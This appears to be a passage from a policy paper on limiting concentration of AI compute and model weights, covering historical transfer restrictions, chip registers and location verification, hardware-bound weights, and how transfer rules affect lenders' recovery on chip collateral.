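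For the first 20 years, nobody could sell shares in corporations created under the Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act (ANCSA). *Issuing New Stock in ANCSA Corporations* (Blair, 2016) explains that holders also can't pledge the shares or promise to transfer them later, and that creditors can't take them, even in bankruptcy. These are among the strictest transfer restrictions on any company's shares, although heirs can still inherit the shares.

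As 1991 approached, Native leaders worried that outsiders would buy up the shares and gain both the companies and their land. According to Schneider, the Alaska Federation of Natives led the campaign to change the law. Congress extended the ban indefinitely but let the shareholders of each corporation vote to end it. Its stated reason in *Public Law 100-241* (1988) was that shareholders should decide for themselves when the restrictions end, and the findings also mention Natives' continued participation in decisions about their property. *ANCSA at 35* (2007) compares the result to an earlier federal law that kept land in Native ownership elsewhere, except that in Alaska the government did not become a trustee.

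The Department of the Interior opposed the campaign because the department put individual rights ahead of group rights. A White House file in the Reagan Library contains a more detailed version of the same objection. The 1971 act had assured shareholders that they could sell at fair value from 1991, and the new law took that away unless a majority completed a complicated voting procedure. The objection is serious for a shareholder who needs money. But free sale would have created the same problem as tradable shares of compute, since even shareholders who wanted to keep control might each have had a reason to sell.

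Ownership of the corporations is still very dispersed. The ANCSA Regional Association's *ANCSA Economic Impact Report* (2019), with data up to 2012, counts more than 100,000 shareholders, most of them Alaska Natives, in the 12 regional corporations. That is an average of over 8,000 per corporation. If 8,000 people hold 100 shares each, the HHI for ownership is 1.25, and more than 4,000 of them must vote together to outvote the rest.

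Elected boards and the managers they appoint hold day-to-day control, according to *Regional Alaska Native Corporations* (2012), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office. In an ordinary company, a board that performs badly risks being replaced by someone who buys enough shares, but the ban on selling shares removes that risk. Outside oversight is also weaker than usual. The corporations don't have to file reports with the federal securities regulator. The 1971 act promises shareholders equivalent information, but Radio Canada International's *Review of Alaska Native corporations raises accountability questions* reports that the auditors could not confirm that shareholders were getting it.

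The ban has also favoured the people who got shares in 1971. Natives born later get new shares only if existing shareholders vote to issue them, which may reduce everyone's dividends. By 2012, shareholders of five of the 13 regional corporations had done so (the thirteenth, for Natives living outside Alaska, had been insolvent since 2007). Others born after 1971 have to wait to inherit shares.

The shares have no market price, so nobody can calculate the cost of the ban as Kroetz and colleagues did for fish. It is also unknown how many people would have sold. Still, the Alaskan ban is the best evidence that an outright ban can preserve dispersed ownership for half a century. The conditions were unusually favourable, since Congress created the shares and divided them equally on the first day. A ban on transferring chips would start with five companies owning 71 percent. The Alaskan rule would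 be a better model for public stakes in AI companies, or for the personal share of compute that Altman has suggested.

### Privatisation vouchers in Russia

From October 1992, the Russian government offered every citizen a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. People could use vouchers to bid for shares in state companies, put them into an investment fund, or sell them to anyone for cash. Buyers could collect any number of vouchers. The programme ended in mid-1994, after more than 10,000 companies had become largely privately owned.

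Several hundred funds collected about a third of the vouchers, and dealers bought many more in the street and on exchanges. Vouchers did not carry the owner's name, so there is no reliable count of how many the largest buyers ended up with. People who sold for cash usually got little. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, economists who advised the government, calculate in *Privatizing Russia* (1995) that the auction prices valued all of Russian industry at less than $12 billion.

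But vouchers gave outsiders control of relatively few companies, because the government also let employees buy shares on favourable terms. Most companies chose an option that let their workers and managers buy 51 percent of the shares. Soon afterwards, these insiders held about two-thirds of the shares in the average company. Managers often gained control in practice by buying workers' shares or telling workers how to vote.

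Some of the most valuable companies changed hands later, without vouchers. In late 1995 the government borrowed from Russian banks and pledged its shares in oil and metal companies as collateral. When it didn't repay, the lenders organised auctions of the shares, which they or their associates usually won. A bank controlled by Vladimir Potanin obtained 38 percent of Norilsk Nickel, one of the world's largest nickel producers, for a loan of $170 million.

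By 2003, according to Guriev and Rachinsky (2005) in *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism*, 22 business groups controlled roughly 40 percent of the industry surveyed. The same people often acquired assets by several routes, so it is hard to say how much of this began with vouchers. Treisman (2010), in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*, argues that the 1995 deals explain less of it than commonly thought, and that managers from the Soviet period benefited most from them. Either way, a ban on selling vouchers would have prevented only part of the concentration.

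Czechoslovakia tried something close to such a ban. Citizens registered their voucher points in their own names and could not sell them, but they could assign them to investment funds. In the first round, in 1992, funds received about 70 percent of the points, and banks had set up many of the largest funds. A small number of fund managers gained most of the votes while the ban on sales stayed in place.

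Personal shares of compute could follow the same path. If people couldn't sell their shares but could let a company manage them, the companies with the best-known AI products would probably end up managing most of the shares. The Russian loans are more relevant to large clusters, because the government was the seller and transferred assets by defaulting on loans. A restriction on chip transfers would need to cover repossession and sales by the state.

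### Founders' shares with extra votes

Many technology companies give their founders and early investors shares with extra votes, often ten each. In many of these companies, such a share becomes an ordinary one-vote share when its holder sells it, so the buyer doesn't get the extra votes. There are usually exceptions for family trusts. Since 2018 the Hong Kong stock exchange has required this conversion in companies that list there with such shares.

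Suppose a company has 100 million shares. The founder has 10 million with ten votes each, early investors have 20 million of the same kind, and the public has 70 million with one vote each. The founder has 27 percent of the 370 million votes. The early investors then sell all their shares to the public, and those shares drop to one vote each. Only 190 million votes remain, and the founder now has 53 percent of them without having bought any shares.

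If the votes had survived the sale, one buyer could have taken over the early investors' 54 percent and controlled the company. Because the votes lapsed, control went to the founder instead. Control would have spread only if the founder had sold too, and a founder has good reason not to, because with ten votes per share, one person can keep half the votes with just over 9 percent of the shares.

*The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2017) criticises share structures that let founders keep extra votes indefinitely. Snap's two founders, for example, were in their twenties when the company first sold shares to the public and could remain in charge for decades. A founder's talent may justify extra votes at first, but markets change and the founder may become the wrong person for the job. The founder also bears little of the resulting loss. Suppose a founder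 who owns 10 percent of a $100 billion company could raise its value by $10 billion by stepping aside. The founder's own shares would gain only $1 billion, so if the founder values control at $3 billion, he or she will stay.

This is entrenchment, in which people keep control however badly they use it, because nobody can take it from them. Making control non-transferable can increase entrenchment. A buyer who could run the company better might have paid this founder more than $3 billion for the votes, but votes that lapse on sale are worth nothing to the buyer.

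Bebchuk and Kastiel propose that the extra votes expire after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless the other shareholders vote to keep them. Sharfman replied in *The Undesirability of Mandatory Time-Based Sunsets in Dual Class Share Structures* (2019) that investors know the terms when they buy, and that a fixed date could remove a founder whose plans are still succeeding. In *The Problem of Sunsets* (2019), Fisch and Solomon also find fixed dates arbitrary. They would rather end the extra votes after an event, such as the founder leaving the company or selling most of their shares.

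The evidence supports Bebchuk and Kastiel more on timing than on the remedy. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2018) compares companies that have extra-vote shares with similar companies that don't. Investors valued the first group more highly when they went public, but that premium faded and later became a discount. This suggests that the cost of entrenchment grows over time, but it doesn't show that a compulsory end date would remove the discount. Share prices also don't measure how much power a founder has over people outside the company.

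A version for chips might let a laboratory sell a cluster but not its permission to run more than a certain number of chips together, which would lapse on the sale. The buyer would have to apply for a new permission or use the chips in smaller groups. This would stop a competitor from buying a ready-made frontier cluster, but it would also lower the cluster's price and give the laboratory another reason to keep it. Bebchuk and Kastiel's remedy, a permission that expires on a fixed date whether or not anyone sells, would deal with that problem. Neither version would be very effective for weights, because a model works just as well for a buyer without permission.

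### Dispersal, entrenchment and other routes

A transfer limit can keep holdings dispersed, protect the people who already have control, or lead others to gain control by a route the limit doesn't cover. The same limit can have more than one of these effects.

| Case | Dispersal kept | Incumbents entrenched | Concentration by another route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska's fishing quotas | Partly: fewer holders, none dominant | Partly: original recipients have larger holdings and hired skippers | Use shifted to fewer boats |
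| Alaska Native corporations | Yes, for shares | Yes, for boards and the 1971 generation | Little sign of it |
| Russian vouchers (no limit) | No | Yes: Soviet-era managers | Employee share sales and the loans of 1995 |
| Czechoslovak vouchers (no sale) | On paper only | Unclear | Investment funds |
| Extra votes that lapse on sale | Only if the founder sells | Yes | Others' sales raise the founder's share |

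A register of owners would show only some of this. The halibut fishery's register lists more than 2,000 holders but not how many of them hire someone else to fish, and Czechoslovakia's listed millions of people who had handed their points to a few hundred funds. To judge a restriction on frontier compute, a regulator would also have to record who chooses the jobs the chips run. Entrenchment would become visible only over several years, if the leading holders stayed the same even when newcomers had better models or could make better use of the chips.

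## Whether the restriction can be enforced on chips and on weights

To enforce a transfer restriction on frontier compute, a regulator has to know who controls which chips and when that changes. Most of the available tools come from export enforcement, where officials mainly want to know whether a chip has reached a forbidden country. Enforcing a limit on concentration of power is harder, because one American company can pass control of a cluster to another without moving it.

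### Registers and serial numbers

The basic tool is a register of chips. The chipmaker would enter each chip's serial number at the first sale, and buyers and sellers would have to report every later transfer. Each entry would need to name the chip's owner, the company that houses it, its main user and the parent companies of all three. If the register left out parent companies, a change of control such as SpaceX's purchase of xAI might not change any entry.

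The duty to report would have to cover everyone in the supply chain. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators in December 2026 that Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which sell finished systems to data centres, and that Nvidia sees very little after its sale. Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs* also reports his testimony that Nvidia suspended shipments to a customer in Singapore after the customer would not let it open certain boxes at one site.

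Auditors would compare the register with the chips in the racks, and a sample is usually enough. If a fraction *f* of a holder's registered chips is missing and an auditor looks for *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is

$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^n$$

Suppose a laboratory has secretly sold 1,000 of its 100,000 registered chips. An auditor who picks 300 chips at random from the register and tries to locate them has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing.

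Checking a company's racks against the register finds holders with too few chips, whereas the danger for concentration of power is a holder with too many. But the missing chips may have gone to a secret buyer, so a shortfall at one company is a reason to look for one. The method fails for chips that nobody registered, including the millions that chipmakers sold before the register existed, so the register would have to start with a declaration of existing stock.

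Records such as serial numbers, which have already turned up in smuggling cases, can show where a server came from, but only after someone has found it. Berlinski's *The Serial Number* recounts Bloomberg's discovery that a Shanghai company had pledged a rack of 72 restricted Nvidia chips for a $14 million loan and put the rack's serial number on the application. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* reports that the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said it had shipped the servers reportedly found in Shanghai to a customer in Malaysia.

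A rule that covers only very large holders is easier to enforce than one against smuggling, because smugglers can split their shipments into small lots. At a threshold of 200,000 H100s, or one percent of the compute sold by the end of 2025, the chips alone draw about 140 megawatts. A company could spread them over many sites, but it would have trouble hiding the electricity bills and the purchases from an auditor.

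### How a location check works

The cheapest way to find out where a chip is running is to time its replies, which is called a ping check. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Nvidia already puts a digital certificate into each of its data-centre chips in the factory, which lets the chip sign data this way (CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026)).

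Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the greatest possible distance in kilometres is

$$d = 100\,t$$

Suppose the register lists a chip as being in Malaysia, and a server in Singapore gets a reply from it in 5 milliseconds. The chip is then within 500 kilometres of Singapore. It can't be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. A slow reply proves much less, since ordinary network traffic could have caused the delay.

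Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate by the research centre CSET in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not neighbouring data centres owned by competing companies.

IAPS, an AI policy think tank, estimates in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It recommends combining location checks with a central chip registry. CSET finds ping checks more cost-effective than inspections, but would still add a few inspections. One reason to inspect is that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* therefore proposes recognising chips by traits of their hardware.

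*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) compares several methods that officials could introduce within about a year. The methods differ in how much they would help enforce a limit on concentration of power.

| Method | What it can miss | Use for a limit on concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Site inspection | Places the inspector doesn't visit | High, since a few large holders are feasible to inspect |
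| Video tour led by an auditor | Staged or AI-generated footage | Moderate, as a cheaper check between visits |
| Ping check | Chips in transit or storage | Low, since control can change without movement |
| Check on a buyer's owners | Changes after the sale | High, since it can link companies with the same owner |
| Check of declared use against business records | Uses that fit the customer's normal business | Low, since a dominant laboratory may declare its use honestly |

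Avellar also considers having BIS accredit independent auditors, because BIS has too few staff for the number of chips in circulation. A regulator trying to limit concentration of power could use the same auditors and would have far fewer companies to watch.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tracking software

Congress may soon make some of these checks compulsory for exported chips. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on the final version.

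The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips that companies send abroad. An early draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), allowed for on-site audits, certificates from American companies that keep control of their chips, and ping checks. The Act would do little to reveal the accumulation of chips inside the United States, where most AI compute is.

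The chip industry's trade association called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could comply. Nvidia did not confirm this, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some AI-focused cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, software that verifies which chips they have and where the chips are. The companies could then show this information to Commerce Department auditors. Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Even if these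 were all B300s, they would amount to less than 2 percent of the AI compute that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025.

Press accounts differ on whether Nvidia receives the data its Fleet Intelligence software collects. Korea JoongAng Daily cites a TechCrunch report that the software does not provide data directly to Nvidia and can't identify smuggled chips by itself. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) says the software runs on the customer's servers and sends its readings to a cloud service run by Nvidia. Either way, the customer has to install it, so it is better at letting honest companies prove where their chips are than at finding stolen ones.

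Official figures on diversion come mainly from prosecutions. In October 2026 US authorities arrested a man they accused of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore (El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026)). A broker in New York pleaded guilty in a case involving $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers. According to a senator's office quoted in *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, reports had identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each.

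Nvidia says the diversion found in recent court cases was "less than one half of one percent" (The Vanguard USA, *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*, 2026), presumably of its sales. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling into China would be about 1.5 to 8 percent of all AI compute sold by the end of 2025. Both could be right, because court cases include only the smuggling that investigators have found. Nvidia also has an interest in a low figure.

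### Weights that run only on approved chips

Someone who secretly sells a model's weights still has the model, so checking the seller's inventory wouldn't reveal the sale. A ban on transferring weights therefore has to prohibit copying them to machines that someone else controls. It can't prohibit all copying, because developers make many copies to serve their customers, often in rented data centres.

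Whistleblowers may be the regulator's best source of information about illegal copies of model weights. The Senate has passed a bill that would give people who report chip smuggling 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines. A similar reward could work well for weights, because a large laboratory could hardly use a competitor's model without some of its own engineers knowing.

Engineers may also be able to bind weights to particular hardware. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, propose adding a device to AI chips that would enforce rules on the chip itself. With their design, hardware-bound weights could work as follows:

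1. The manufacturer seals each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small secure processor, which handles all data going in or out.
2. A developer trains a model on these chips. The secure processor encrypts the weights before they leave the enclosure, so the stored file is unreadable without a key.
3. Before another chip can run the model, its secure processor signs a message that identifies the chip and the software on it. Engineers call this attestation.
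4. A key server checks the signature and looks for the chip on a list of approved devices.
5. If the chip is on the list, the server sends the key in a form that only that chip can read. The chip decrypts the weights inside its enclosure and sends out only the model's answers.

This would make weights behave much more like chips. When a regulator approved a sale, it could add the buyer's chips to the list and remove the seller's. The seller's copies would then stop working once their current keys expired. A developer could also lease a model for a year without having to trust the customer to delete it. With ordinary files, no one can verify either arrangement.

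Some of the technology needed to enforce a restriction already exists. Nvidia's recent chips support confidential computing, which protects data from other people with access to the machine, and they can attest to their identity and configuration. A developer can use these features to guard its weights on rented servers, and it can hold the keys itself because it wants to keep the weights secret. A transfer restriction also has to work against a developer that wants to sell its weights, so someone else would have to control the keys.

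Petrie and colleagues' design could deal with an unwilling developer, but in 2024 it was still a proposal. They described an effort to build a prototype for less than $5,000 per unit that was not meant to meet all their security requirements. They expected the full system to take several years and were unsure how secure it would be. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025) proposes licensing weights to a single device so that users can't move them to another. The preprint mainly covers personal computers and office workstations, which are much smaller than the clusters that run frontier models.

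Hardware binding has some limits even in theory. It works only on chips that have the device, so a developer could train a model on older chips and store the weights unencrypted. The enclosure would also have to withstand attacks by governments, which might spend a great deal to get a leading model. One readable copy of the weights can be duplicated any number of times, whereas a smuggler who gets one chip past a location check gains only that chip. Changing the list of approved chips would not affect the copied weights.

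### Distillation and published weights

A model is useful only if its answers leave the chip, and a customer can train a similar model on those answers alone, a method called distillation, without having a key to the original. The developer can look for suspicious customers and limit how many questions they ask, but this restricts access rather than transfer. A law could treat the new model as a copy, but a regulator would have to show where its training data came from.

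Published weights weaken the restriction even more, because nobody can recall them. How much they weaken it depends on how far they trail the best private models. If they trailed by six months, anyone with enough chips could run a model about as good as the best private one of six months earlier, regardless of any law on selling private weights. The restriction would then matter only for the most recent six months of progress.

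Some evidence from 2026 suggests that developers of open models have been able to use much the same hardware as the leading closed laboratories. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using* describes a study by UnemploymentLabs, an independent research group. Developers start training with random numbers, and the pattern of those numbers depends on how many processing units the chip has. The group found that patterns in the published weights of DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3.1 and two other Chinese models match Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Berlinski says OpenAI and Anthropic train their frontier models on these chips.

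The study suggests that the open developers were not limited to an older generation of chips. It does not show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. Similar hardware also does not make the open developers' models as good as those of the leading American laboratories, which probably have many more of these chips.

These gaps weaken an export control, which is meant to keep a capability from certain countries. They do much less harm to a limit on concentration, because distillation and publication mostly help companies that are behind. A transfer is more dangerous when it gives the strongest holder a competitor's private model or the sole right to use it. Mergers and exclusive contracts between large companies leave records, and courts could refuse to enforce an illegal exclusive contract, which would leave the developer free to sell the same model to others.

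### Power for chipmakers and their governments

Hardware controls could themselves concentrate power. A chipmaker that can see its customers' inventories knows which of them are growing and could favour some over others. Without waiting for a law, Nvidia already requires cloud companies in Southeast Asia to join its monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

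A power to switch chips off would be much more dangerous than a power to locate them, because a government could use it to stop a laboratory it disliked without seizing any buildings. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill of that name by the campaign group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, points out that the bill says it should not be read as requiring a kill switch. But Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require an advanced chip to verify its licence before it could connect.

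Foreign customers have similar worries. China's cybersecurity agency has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, and Nvidia denies that there are any. In a post quoted in PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech that uses the 'confidential computing capabilities'*, Nvidia's chief security officer argued that no secret backdoor is good. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, adds that a tracking system would give attackers a new target. In Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, an industry group objects that checks on what customers run would deepen allies' distrust of American technology.

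Petrie and colleagues try to limit this power through the system's design. Anyone could inspect the design and software, and no data would leave the device without its owner's permission. New rules would need signatures from several parties. If there were nine signatories and a rule needed six signatures, any four could block it. Each chip might have to install an update every three months to keep running, which could let signatories stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign. To prevent this, chips could return to a permanently approved version with only a basic rule, such as a maximum cluster size.

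An open chip design does not prove that the factory followed it, and TSMC does most of the world's advanced packaging. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* suggests that neutral bodies verify production, with stricter checks for the most important chips. It concludes that no single technique gives enough protection.

The reply is stronger on engineering than on politics. Shared signatures disperse power only if the signatories are independent of one another, but the United States could pressure its allies or order American chipmakers to use a different system. China would have little reason to trust signatories chosen by the United States.

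A regulator can enforce a cap on chip holdings through a register and regular audits, without the power to switch chips off. Restricting weights is more difficult. The regulator could police mergers and contracts, but it would depend on insiders to reveal a secret copy. If the weights were locked to particular hardware, whoever controlled the keys could decide who may run the most capable models.

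## Collateral value when a lender cannot freely sell

A restriction that binds chip owners also binds their lenders. When a borrower stops paying, the lender takes the collateral and usually sells it. Under a transfer restriction, the lender may need approval to take control of a cluster and again to sell it, and fewer buyers may qualify. Lenders account for this before they lend, so the restriction also affects borrowers who never default.

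### What the lender recovers

The collateral is worth its resale price to the lender, less the discount for a forced sale, the value lost while the lender waits, and the costs of the sale. If chips are worth *P* on the day of default and lose a share *m* of their value each month, a lender that sells them after *t* months at a discount *d*, with costs *C*, recovers

$$R = P\,(1-m)^t\,(1-d) - C$$

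Suppose the chips are worth $100 million and lose 3 percent of their value each month. A lender that may sell to anyone finds a buyer after two months at a 10 percent discount and gets about $84.7 million before costs. A lender that may sell only to approved buyers needs nine months and accepts a 30 percent discount, because few bidders compete. It gets about $53.2 million, or 37 percent less. If guards, insurance and lawyers cost $500,000 a month, the proceeds fall to $83.7 million and $48.7 million, and the gap widens to 42 percent.

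The lender's recovery varies a lot among the six transfer restriction designs. The waiting times and discounts below are assumptions, and the recovery figures exclude costs.

| Design | Assumed sale | Recovery on $100 million of chips |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 2 months, 10% discount | $84.7 million |
| Cap that excludes the largest buyers | 2 months, 20% discount | $75.3 million |
| Eligible holders, on a list that the regulator keeps ready | 2 months, 30% discount | $65.9 million |
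| Case-by-case approval | 9 months, 30% discount | $53.2 million |
| Minimum holding period of two years, which restarts when the lender takes the chips | 24 months, 10% discount | $43.3 million |
| Surrender to a public body | Price set by law | Whatever the law provides |
| Outright ban | No sale | Nothing, unless the lender can run the chips or rent them out |

A holding period does more damage here than case-by-case approval because chips lose value so quickly. Legislators could avoid most of that damage by exempting lenders from the holding period. The cap does the least harm in this example, but it would do more in a slump if the companies at the cap were the only ones with money to buy a large cluster.

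A 3 percent monthly loss of value is plausible for AI chips and may be too low. Quinn Emanuel's *Emerging Litigation Risks in Financing AI Data Centers Boom* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reports that rental rates for Nvidia's H100 have fallen roughly 70 to 90 percent since 2023. Over three years, that is 3.3 to 6.2 percent a month, although resale prices need not fall as fast as rents. Estimates of how long chips stay useful also vary. CoreWeave, a cloud company that borrows against its chips, spreads their cost over six years in its accounts. Lawyers and engineers who work on data center projects generally assume three or four years, and some analysts assume two or three.

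The discount is even harder to predict. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) compares clusters with aircraft, which have certified appraisers, a global registry and standard maintenance records. Lenders against AI chips have little more than a rental price index that started in 2024. The price also depends on whether the cluster works. About 9 percent of these chips fail each year, or around 50 a day in a cluster of 200,000, and the engineers who know its faults may leave when the borrower collapses. The chip register that regulators need for enforcement could also help lenders if it recorded sale prices and repairs as well as owners.

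Lenders can also expect disputes in court. In the United States they sell seized equipment under Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model commercial law that the states have adopted. Quinn Emanuel expects borrowers to argue that lenders' chip sales were not commercially reasonable. A short list of permitted buyers would help a lender explain a low price, but the borrower could answer that the lender should have asked the regulator to approve a buyer who would pay more. The chips would lose another 3 percent of their value for each month of argument.

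Some lenders might try to sell the borrowing company instead of its chips. *Lending and Taking Security in the United States* (Ridley and Silnicki, 2025) reports that lenders often take a company's shares as security. If a special-purpose vehicle owns only a cluster, its shares are worth about as much as the cluster. A transfer rule without a change-of-control clause would let the lender sell the vehicle to anyone, including the largest laboratory. With the clause, the lender would face the same delay and discount as in a sale of chips.

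### Renting the chips where they stand

A lender that has to wait for a buyer loses much less if it can rent the chips out in the meantime. If the chips' value equals the total rent they will earn after running costs, ignoring interest, then the 3 percent they lose each month equals that month's net rent, which is $3 million in the first month.

Nine months of rent bring the lender $24.0 million. With the $53.2 million from the restricted sale, the total is $77.2 million, only $7.5 million less than in a free sale. If the chips stand idle for two months before someone rents them, the rent falls to $18.1 million and the total to $71.3 million. Renting therefore recovers between just over half and about three-quarters of what the restriction cost the lender.

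This works only if the law lets the lender rent. A regulator that treats long leases as transfers would have to approve the tenant as well as the eventual buyer. Legislators could exempt rentals of a few months, or rentals to customers below the large-holder threshold, without much risk of concentration. But filling a very large cluster with small customers takes time, and the leading laboratories are the customers most able to rent all of it at once.

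Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute under a contract that runs to May 2029, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing shows its AI infrastructure*. Anthropic competes with SpaceX's own AI models, so a cluster can evidently earn rent from its owner's competitor without being moved. But SpaceX is solvent and has its own engineers, and a lender that has just seized a cluster might have to charge much less rent.

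### The rights of xAI's lenders

McNulty reports that some lenders already have such a right. She writes that the lenders behind a $5 billion debt package that xAI arranged in June 2025 could take over xAI's Colossus cluster if the company defaulted, and rent it to other AI companies until the debt was repaid.

Other accounts of the debt do not confirm this. Fortune (2025), which McNulty cites for the contract, describes two kinds of term loan and a set of secured notes, all for general corporate purposes. Bautzer, who covered the same debt for Reuters, lists $3 billion of bonds at 12.5 percent and two loans of $1 billion each, but mentions no right to rent out the chips. The contract could contain such a right without reporters knowing, but McNulty's newsletter is the only evidence that it does.

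McNulty may have combined two deals. She names the investment firm Apollo as the lender that would end up renting out chips, but she also describes Apollo as a lender to a separate vehicle for xAI's second cluster, Colossus 2. According to TechInformed, that vehicle was to raise about $7.5 billion from investors and borrow up to $12.5 billion, then buy Nvidia chips and lease them to xAI. Since the vehicle owns the chips, it could presumably try to lease them to another company if xAI stopped paying.

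It would have trouble doing so without xAI's cooperation. Longport points out that the chips were to go into xAI's own data centres, that moving them would be expensive, and that other buyers might be hard to find. A lender that wants to rent out chips without moving them therefore needs rights over the building, its electricity and its network as well as the chips.

Longport also notes that investors put up nearly 40 percent of the money, compared with 10 to 20 percent in other recent data-centre deals. This protects the lenders because the investors lose their money first. If the vehicle spent the full $20 billion on chips and xAI defaulted at once, an unrestricted sale on the terms above would bring $16.9 billion, well over the $12.5 billion debt. A sale to approved buyers after nine months would bring $10.6 billion, leaving the lenders $1.9 billion short despite the investors' unusually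 large share.

The lenders of June 2025 no longer have any claim on Colossus. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X, xAI to Repay $17.5 Billion Debt as SpaceX IPO Nears* (2026) reported on 2 March that xAI and the social network X would repay their debts in full, two months before McNulty described the right as if it still existed. SpaceX, which had by then bought xAI, replaced the debt with a $20 billion loan from a group of banks, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX used a $20 billion bridge loan to slash Musk’s debt costs*. Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX refinanced debt with stopgap $20 billion loan before IPO filing* (2026) reports that the new loan replaced two loans tied to X and three xAI borrowings.

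### The Firmus loan

The most direct evidence that transfer rules can deter lenders comes from a loan to Firmus Technologies, a data-centre company in Singapore. The Japanese bank Nomura had lent Firmus $120 million for four years and wanted to sell the loan to private credit funds, which lend investors' money outside the banking system. In late February 2025, Nomura was struggling to sell any of the loan, according to Aldred's *Nomura Struggles to Selldown Funded $120M 4Y Private Credit Facility*.

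Two people familiar with the loan told Aldred that the funds were worried about US export controls. Much of the money was for Nvidia chips that Firmus could lawfully use in Singapore, India and Australia but that nobody could lawfully export to China. The funds feared that the United States would act against Chinese companies that rented such chips abroad. One of Aldred's sources would not have shown the deal to an investment committee. Policy did move in the direction the funds feared when BIS warned suppliers about this kind of rental in May 2025.

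The loan's interest rate was 10 to 11 percentage points above SOFR, the benchmark rate for dollar loans. Each point added $1.2 million a year in interest on $120 million. By comparison, xAI offered 7.25 points above SOFR on one of its June 2025 loans, according to Bautzer, and McNulty puts CoreWeave's early chip-backed deals at about 8.5 points.

A lower resale value can explain only a small part of a rate like this. Suppose a lender is owed $70 million by a company whose chips are worth $100 million when it defaults. An unrestricted sale on the earlier terms would repay the lender in full. The restricted sale would bring $53.2 million, so the lender would lose $16.8 million, or 24 percent of the loan. If the borrower has a 5 percent chance of defaulting each year, the expected loss is about 1.2 percent of the loan a year. An extra 1.2 points of interest would cover that loss, and the rest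 of the margin has to cover other risks.

Firmus had several of those. It was a fairly young company, its cooling technology came out of bitcoin mining, and one founder had served a prison sentence for insider trading. Aldred's sources did not say whether other creditors would be paid before Nomura. A person close to the deal disputed the gloomy account and described "strong interest" from some investors, but agreed that these investors were looking closely at who would use the chips.

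The case therefore shows that a restriction can deter lenders before it exists, but one loan cannot show how many lenders it deters or how much it lowers chip prices. The funds also feared an export control on rentals, which differs from a limit on concentration. Under the export control, Firmus would have lost some customers, but buyers in most countries would still have been free to take its chips. A limit on large holdings would hardly affect what a company of Firmus's size could hold, but it could exclude the biggest buyers when Firmus's lenders came to sell the chips.

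### Native American land that owners cannot sell

Chip-backed lending is too new to show the long-term effects of a ban on transfers, but there are decades of evidence from land. *Property Rights without Transfer Rights* (Dippel, Frye and Leonard, 2020) studies Native American reservations, where owners can sell some plots but not neighboring ones.

The pattern goes back to 1887, when the US government began dividing reservation land among Native households, usually 160 acres for the head of each. It held every plot in trust at first, so households could use their land but not sell it. Local officials later converted some plots to full ownership. Congress stopped the process in 1934 and left the remaining plots in trust indefinitely. Their owners still cannot mortgage them, because a bank could not take the land.

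Dippel and colleagues used satellite images to compare about 42,000 trust plots with 26,000 fully owned ones. In 2012, crops covered 28 percent of the average fully owned plot and 11 percent of the average trust plot. Much of this gap came from differences in the land rather than the right to sell, because officials had tended to convert better land to full ownership. Dippel and colleagues therefore compared plots only within squares two miles across, where the two groups had similar soil, elevation and slope. This reduced the gap from 17 percentage points to about 4.5.

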